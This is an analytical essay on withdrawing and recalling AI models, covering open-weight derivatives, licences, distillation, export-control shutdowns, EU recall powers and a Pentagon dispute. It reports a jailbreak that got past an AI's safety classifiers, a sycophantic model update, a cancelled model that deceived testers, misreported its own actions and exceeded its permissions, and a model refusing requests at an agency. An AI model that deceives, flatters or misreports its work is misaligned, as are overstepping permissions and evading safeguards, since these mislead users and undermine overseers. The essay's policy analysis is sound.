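When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, the deletion did not remove the models other people had made from it. The size of this problem was hard to judge until Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, using the labels with which uploaders declare a model's parent. They distinguished four kinds of derivative: fine-tuned models, compressed models, merges of several models, and adapters, which are small add-ons that alter a model's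 behaviour.

One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had 18 direct derivatives, of which 5 were fine-tuned and 13 compressed. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own, but one had a great many, and the whole family came to 147 models over five generations. If IBM deleted the original page, the other 146 models would remain, many of them controlled by people IBM has never dealt with.

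*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models at least two steps removed from their original accounted for 7% of downloads on Hugging Face. If a withdrawn model were typical, a host that removed it and all its direct derivatives would therefore remove the versions that account for most downloads.

To remove the copies, the host would first have to find them. Cascading revocation works in a database because the database records every grant. Hugging Face has only a partial record, which depends on uploaders truthfully declaring the parent model, and someone evading a takedown has no reason to do so. Names are also unreliable, since one copy of WizardLM-2-7B is called *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*.

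A host can instead compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, but this catches little besides exact copies. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive page by the user ZXC172, links to two files. The first has the same hash as Runway's upload. The second is the same model with its numbers stored at lower precision and a description added at the front, so it makes much the same pictures but has a different hash. Merges are also difficult to handle, because a merged model may have one withdrawn parent and three legitimate ones.

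Licence restrictions also get lost as models are modified and re-released. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to move from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones, for example from Llama 3's licence to Apache 2.0, sometimes in violation of the parent's terms. Documentation gets shorter from one generation to the next, and a third of all models had no descriptive page where a warning could appear. Peng and colleagues had earlier found the same loss of restrictions on a small scale, among models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft allowed only noncommercial research with the dataset, but only 3 of the 21 repositories of these models repeated that restriction, and the other 18 permitted commercial use.

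*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports an apparently opposite trend, in which models whose licences contain an acceptable-use policy are taking a growing share of downloads from fully open ones. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns how licences change between a parent model and its derivative, while this one concerns downloads, which depend heavily on a few popular originals. Developers may be attaching more conditions to their models while the people who adapt them keep dropping those conditions.

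### What a licence can reach

Meta's Llama licence lets Meta terminate the agreement for breach, after which the user must delete the model. According to the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas (*Llama Community License Agreement*), the agreement doesn't specify whether a user gets time to correct the breach first. Termination is a serious threat to a company that has built a product on Llama, because the company has customers, can be found and has something to lose in court.

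The OpenRAIL licences, designed for AI models, go further on paper. Stable Diffusion was released under one of them, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which aims to combine open distribution with limits on harmful use. Clause 7 of the OpenRAIL text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, reserves the licensor's right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise".

The clause permits the licensor to use a kill switch but does not provide one. Weights saved on a user's disk do not connect to the publisher, so the licensor could disable them remotely only if it had built a mechanism into the model's software, and the user could remove that. Like Meta's termination clause, it also gives the developer no power over users who follow the terms. According to the comment quoted in *Legal issue(s)*, the Stable Diffusion licence also makes its copyright grant "perpetual" and "irrevocable",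 so the volunteers who put the model back online could do so lawfully if they passed on the licence's restrictions.

The drafters' commentary on the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* argues that restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them, because someone always could, but it accepts that they may not be enough for openly released models.

Use restrictions become harder to enforce as a model is passed on. Anyone who redistributes an OpenRAIL model must make the restrictions an "enforceable provision" of the next agreement. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, asks who is supposed to enforce that provision. Suppose a developer licenses a model to A, A passes it to B, and B misuses it. If only A can enforce the restriction against B, the developer has to rely on A, who may not care. A better-drafted licence could settle this by giving the original developer a direct right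 to enforce the restrictions against everyone who receives the model.

Better-drafted license terms would not help against a holder whom nobody can identify. A licensor enforces termination by sending a letter and then suing, and must know the holder's name to do either. Meta's notice reached 403 repositories because GitHub knew where they were and could delete them itself. The people who had downloaded the torrent had not given Meta their names or agreed to any terms. A regulator with the power to order deletion also has to know whom to order.

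### Training on a hosted model's answers

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the weights on its own server, but a customer can still imitate the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. A rival can collect those answers through ordinary customer accounts. Training on machine-written text is not unusual. The WizardLM team, for example, described a "fully AI powered" system that produced the training data for WizardLM-2.

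Revoking access is more useful against a rival that trains a model on the provider's answers than against a leaked file of weights, because the rival has to collect the answers gradually. If it needs a million answers, a provider that closes its accounts after 200,000 prevents four fifths of the collection. Revocation prevents nothing once the rival has all the answers it needs, and with leaked weights it is too late after the first complete download. The rival's copy is also usually worse than a leaked one, because it is trained only on answers to the questions the rival asked.

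Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. This suggests that they do not expect to stop it by closing accounts alone. But they also have a commercial reason to lobby, because distillation helps competitors catch up cheaply, so their lobbying is poor evidence of how far dangerous capabilities have spread this way.

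A provider's terms of service bind the customer who accepted them, but someone who later receives a file of saved answers may never have had an account. The Stable Diffusion licence tries to close this gap for open models by defining derivatives to include any model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. Proving that a model was distilled this way would be difficult, because it may share none of the original's weights, whereas a compressed copy still contains recognisable traces of them. The developer would have to argue from similar behaviour.

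### Public copies and private ones

Removal makes a model harder to find and use. The official page disappears, old links and installation scripts fail, and the publisher stops issuing repairs. This may be enough to deter casual users. Time adds to the effect. On its archive page, ZXC172 describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations out of date and says it keeps the model mainly for testing and compatibility. But an outdated image generator can still produce the abusive images that people objected to, and the 2.36 million downloads show that demand for this one remained substantial.

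Download counts are a bad measure of how many people hold a copy. An automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts, which inflates the figure, while a single download can supply an entire company or a torrent whose copies no website counts. The known cases are also a skewed sample. LLaMA and WizardLM-2 became news because copies spread, but reporters would probably not have covered a model that its publisher deleted after three downloads and that never reappeared. Withdrawals of obscure models may therefore often succeed unnoticed.

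Searches also miss copies that people keep private. Peng and his colleagues found no public copy of the original DukeMTMC, but researchers in at least four countries had downloaded the videos over three years, and nobody has established how many of them deleted the files.

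## Hosted models that were withdrawn

A provider that has kept a model on its servers can withdraw it by no longer answering requests, without having to search for copies as a publisher that released them would. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this with widely used models, and access ended within hours or days. The companies had more trouble deciding whom to cut off and dealing with customers who wanted the model back.

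| Model | When the company withdrew it | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | April 2025, three days after release | It flattered users and encouraged rash behaviour | Users went back to an earlier version |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | August 2025, at the launch of GPT-5 | A newer model replaced it | Paying users got it back |
| GPT-4o again | February 2026 | Few people still chose it | It left ChatGPT, with a delay for some business users |
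| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026, three days after release | A US export-control order | Fable 5 returned after 18 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026, before release | It fell short in safety tests | No customer had ever had it |

### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

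On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

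Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

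Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately and had no end date. It still allowed Americans inside the United States to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

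### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

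Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, and that this might take a few weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Another reason may have been officials' suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, which Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. It was unclear which group or how the government had found out. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised the matter in conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

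Anthropic set out its objections the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws the model found in a demonstration were minor and already known. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also suspected that no provider could currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no company could release a leading model.

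That last argument is a good one, because a rule for recalling models has to distinguish minor bypasses from serious ones. It does not refute officials who believed this bypass was serious, but they published no technical evidence for that belief, and some later evidence counts against it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

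### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the export-control bureau can use to tell a company privately, without first consulting the public, that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

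The main legal doubt is whether a person who uses a model on Anthropic's servers receives an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to someone in the country who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable 5's users received no such release, because they sent prompts and got answers without seeing the weights or the source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology.

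The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train an imitation on the model's answers. The essay responds with the example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can work backwards from object code to the source code, with difficulty, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. The comparison helps, but it covers only foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, the problem is that the model never left the country. They can access the technology from across the border but do not possess it, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

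Rozenshtein found the government's authority more plausible. He thought the law applied most clearly to the model's weights, but a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not its customers. Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for developing cyber weapons. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them, which was what the two sides disagreed about. Rozenshtein also pointed out that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which was why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

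The letter was also a poor match for the rule it cited, which concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for evidence of a military-intelligence use, and whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law sets out for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later said that no other agency had reviewed the order and that it did not need such a review.

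No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a startup that had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Another provider receiving such a letter would face the same uncertainty. It would probably comply first and argue later, as Anthropic did, because the penalties apply at once and a court case takes weeks or longer.

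### A fast switch and an imprecise one

Anthropic cut off its users less than five hours after receiving the letter. By comparison, most site owners had still not revoked their exposed certificates three weeks after Heartbleed. Anthropic controlled access to the model and did not need its users to do anything.

It lacked information about who those users were. The order covered a Canadian working in Texas on a temporary visa as well as everyone abroad, so knowing a user's location would not have been enough. Even a perfect check on account holders would miss the many people who reach a model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company's internal tools, sales software and autonomous agents may all send requests to a restricted model on behalf of foreign staff or contractors.

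An imperfect check would have been risky. Suppose a provider has 1,000 users, of whom 400 are permitted and 600 are not, and its check is right 95% of the time for both groups. The check would preserve access for 380 permitted users, but it would also let in 30 prohibited ones, and admitting each of them could be a violation. A provider facing criminal penalties therefore has a strong reason to cut everyone off, including the 400 permitted users, unless the check is nearly perfect or the law excuses honest mistakes.

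R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint where it could easily stop all use, but it had no good way to separate foreigners from Americans there.

Transformer goes further and argues that the government wanted the model withdrawn from everyone and knew that Anthropic had no other way to comply. It offers no direct evidence, but its reading is plausible if Anthropic's source described the 1 p.m. call correctly. In that case, officials had asked for a complete shutdown before they sent an order that did not cover Americans in the United States.

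The first step towards restoring access avoided the nationality problem. On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick's second letter listed them in an annex and expressly covered their foreign employees. Anthropic still could not tell a user's nationality, but it could tell from its existing records whether an account belonged to a listed institution, so it needed no new technology to apply the rule.

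The new letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the original order had barred from the models. Rozenshtein had warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The speed of the withdrawal also caused problems for customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers found automated work frozen partway through a task. A day's warning would have let customers bring such work to a safe stopping point, but it would also have given anyone misusing the model an extra day to use it.

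### The terms of return

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older model.

The improved classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement does not include a rate, but even a low one could affect many people. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests use the technique, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 of the 100 and divert about 10,000 harmless requests. Each false alarm does modest harm, since the user still gets an answer from a weaker model.

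This is a far milder restriction than a shutdown and is similar to the output filters in the deployment corrections proposal. Whether it could have replaced the shutdown is disputed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But Anthropic says officials hadn't given it the details, and the repair was part of two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. The only quick response would have been a pause, which Anthropic did not think the evidence justified.

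Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that when Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited the company's pledge to address security risks and to work on "protocols and standards".

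Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. If they had agreed on such a scale before June, both sides would have had something more definite to argue about. However, most of the companies drafting it sell AI models, so they have an interest in a high threshold for recalls.

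### What the shutdown prevented

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could therefore have got these results from another model the same evening.

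Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but an outside expert who read the report reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the sort of questions defenders normally ask. She was not neutral. Anthropic had chosen her to assess the report, and she signed an open letter against the controls, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Still, she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

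These checks cover only the results in the report and do not show what the same bypass would have produced against a harder target, because a weak model can match a strong one on an easy task. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. If the government had evidence that it did, the shutdown may have prevented some misuse, but outsiders cannot estimate how much.

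The shutdown gave agencies time, which was valuable only if they used it to strengthen their defences. In his reported letters, Lutnick justified restoring access by citing Anthropic's cooperation and safeguards, not stronger agency defences.

The jailbreak is a weaker reason for withdrawing Mythos 5, because Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, and the partners who had Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards. Suspected Chinese access would be a better reason, if officials really did suspect it. The withdrawal also took a tool away from defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the restrictions. Close allies had already been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing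 AI Safety Playbook*.

Shutdowns may also make AI companies less open with the government, a concern that Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, attributes to Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress. A company that expects a reported flaw to lead to a shutdown has a reason to keep the flaw quiet, and the government would then learn of fewer dangers.

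The public evidence therefore suggests that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was no more dangerous, in the respect the government complained about, than several others still on sale. If this was a mistake, it could be corrected. Anthropic restored access in 18 days because it still had the model and the customers' accounts.

### GPT-4o's three withdrawals

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how much users' reactions to a withdrawal depend on the replacement. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) treats this as a possible safety problem because of its effects on mental health and emotional reliance.

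OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of ChatGPT's model on 28 April. Free users had it by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Few people had a reason to resist the rollback, because the update was three days old, users had complained about it, and they already knew the earlier version.

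OpenAI traced the problem partly to training that gave too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings. Users had rewarded individual answers but disliked the resulting model, so their immediate approval was a poor guide to whether the update was good for them.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model, Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reported. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model. Others had become emotionally attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for pleasing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

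The flattering style that appealed to some users was a milder form of the behaviour that OpenAI had rolled back in April. This attachment is a problem for safety because a model that encourages emotional reliance may create the users who object most strongly when the provider tries to remove it. The August reversal shows that customers can get a provider to undo a withdrawal, even when it has the technical power to carry it out. It does not show that OpenAI would have given in if it had thought GPT-4o dangerous, because it was only replacing an old product with a newer one.

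OpenAI's last attempt to withdraw GPT-4o was slower. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use it through the API.

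For a service with 500 million daily users, 0.1% is half a million people. The 0.1% figure may understate how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If the figure counted all users and one in 20 paid, 2% of subscribers were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

Waiting six months for users to move on is a sensible way to retire an obsolete model, but it doesn't help with a dangerous one, which would remain available during that time.

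### Business dependence as a brake

Companies have a more practical reason to resist withdrawal. IBM (2026) surveyed 1,000 senior executives, and 71% said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. According to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, 81% of the executives said a seven-day vendor outage would cause severe or critical disruption, and 91% did not fully understand what their organisation depended on. The survey ran from February to April 2026, so the Fable 5 shutdown did not influence the answers.

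In a survey of business leaders by the automation company Zapier, published on Business Wire, two thirds said they had tried to switch vendors. Of those, 58% said the move had failed or had taken much more effort than they expected, which is about 38% of everyone surveyed. Yet 41% of respondents estimated that they could switch in two to five business days. Zapier sells products to businesses that worry about depending on one supplier, and "much more effort" could mean an extra week of work or an extra year. Still, the gap between respondents' confidence and experience suggests that many customers will discover how dependent they are on a model only when it is withdrawn.

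Traffic data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many companies' models, offer some evidence of what customers did when Fable 5 was shut down. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of this traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the week of 23 June. That was only 1.5 percentage points below its 19.1% share in the week before the release. Anthropic's other models were still available, which presumably kept many customers from leaving.

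GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose to 6.7% of the traffic. The blog reports GLM's earlier share as zero, but its daily figures for an older GLM model imply just under 2%. The shutdown also doesn't explain all of the increase. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the shutdown began, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and would have attracted customers anyway. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, because the service is built for that. A hospital that has tested and approved one model for its records could not switch as quickly.

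GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model under the permissive MIT licence, so some developers who lost access to a hosted model may have moved to one that nobody can withdraw. The effect on OpenRouter was small and its cause is uncertain. But if repeated withdrawals drive customers to open-weight models, each later withdrawal will be able to affect a smaller share of AI use.

Fable 5 was also fairly easy to withdraw, because businesses had used it for only three days. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester expected limited direct losses for this reason, which is consistent with Collingridge's dilemma. But Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion LegalTech alleged each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. A company suing for access has reason to exaggerate, but a startup can quickly come to depend heavily on a new model.

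Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, told the French that AI was now as essential as electricity and that others can shut off infrastructure they control, Nolan reported. The European Commission called the episode a reason to "strengthen its technological sovereignty", according to Tech Brew's *A not-so-fabled hitch*. The US government had shown the same concern about dependence a week earlier, when it demanded that no vendor be able to disable AI systems its forces rely on.

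Dependence on Fable 5 probably affected how it was withdrawn, though it did not prevent the withdrawal. Anthropic resisted the informal request, and officials had to use a legal order. In its statement, Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick resolution, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The pressure to restore the model therefore came from both sides, and it would have existed even if the danger had been real.

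### Stopping a model before release

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by acting before customers have the model. Soon after the Fable 5 shutdown, OpenAI agreed to a US government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and was expected to build into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

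Cyprus Mail reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but did not meet OpenAI's standards for staying within the scope of its instructions and permissions or for telling users about the work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that internal tests found more deception than in the previous model, and that Astra sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. These faults are serious in a model designed to do complex work with less human help, because its users would rely on those accounts to notice mistakes.

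Because OpenAI cancelled the release, no customer was left with unfinished work and none of the model's answers were in circulation. OpenAI did not need to identify anyone's nationality or replace a model that people had grown fond of. It gave up any revenue the release would have brought in, and the public did not get the model's improvements.

A developer that withholds a model normally loses the evidence it would get from early use. That loss matters less once tests have found a serious fault, since a release would expose customers to a known problem. But a developer can cancel a release only over dangers it finds before launch. Anthropic and its partners had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, and Amazon still found a way to bypass them after the release.

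A developer that cancels a release also keeps the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but described an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. The developer's staff may still have access to a model that doesn't meet that bar, and customers' protection from it then depends on how the company uses and guards it.

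## Who may revoke, and how that power is abused or limited

OpenAI chose to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on a government's order. A revoking authority can use its power to protect the public, but also to punish a critic or weaken a competitor. Customers who lose access usually can't tell which was the reason. The law offers some protection by specifying what can trigger a revocation and whom it binds.

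### Recall under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after organisations have started using it. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so a measure can count as a recall even if it retrieves no copies.

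These definitions cover AI systems, the finished products built on models. The Act has a separate power for general-purpose models, which many products use. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

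The Article sets a surprisingly loose condition for a recall. The Commission can demand one wherever it is "necessary and appropriate", but it can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can accept binding commitments instead.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it first used them on 29 August, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. Some concerned security and how companies monitor their models after release. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. That is a small team to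 judge whether a leading model is dangerous enough to recall, though it can bring in outside experts.

National authorities in the EU can recall high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some systems used in hiring and education. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, they can do so even for persistent paperwork failures, such as missing technical documents. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

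The Commission has power over an American company that offers its model in Europe, because the company has European revenue to protect, but much less over the model's later holders. The Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A volunteer who re-uploads a withdrawn model, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, could argue that the upload isn't commercial. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

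### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models because of how they obtained the training data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. Everalbum had combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face-recognition technology, which it also sold to businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

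The FTC applied the same remedy in 2022 to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and, according to the government, collected their data without proper parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any models or algorithms built with it.

These orders go further than most recalls because they require the developer to destroy its own copy of the model. If the developer could keep the model, it would profit from the data it had wrongly collected. Both orders were settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that contested the order.

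An order of this kind binds the company it names. If Everalbum had published its weights, the FTC would have needed a separate legal basis to act against each person who downloaded them, and many would have been abroad. The remedy also applies only when the developer obtained data wrongfully, so it does not help against a dangerous model trained entirely on lawfully collected data.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

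The most contested use of revocation so far began as a contract dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

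The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models without restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence, and required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

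Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. In a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon was therefore revoking Anthropic's access to defence contracts because it feared losing its own access to Claude.

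Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it, see what users ask it, or enforce its restrictions by technical means. The model does not change unless the Pentagon approves a replacement. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. The law in that case also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the record did not show that the Pentagon had considered any. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

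The government had a better case under the other law, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent as well.

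The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused requests at one agency. Judge Lin's order identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The government also said that Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to its restrictions. If that is right, it is a legitimate reason to prefer another supplier, since a commander may not have time to call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, also argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

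But a concern about reliability justifies ending a contract much better than it justifies Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The government's conduct also makes its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "we are very close here" on their draft contract. The D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and saw no connection to Anthropic's public statements, so the two courts, which applied different laws, also disagree about the motive.

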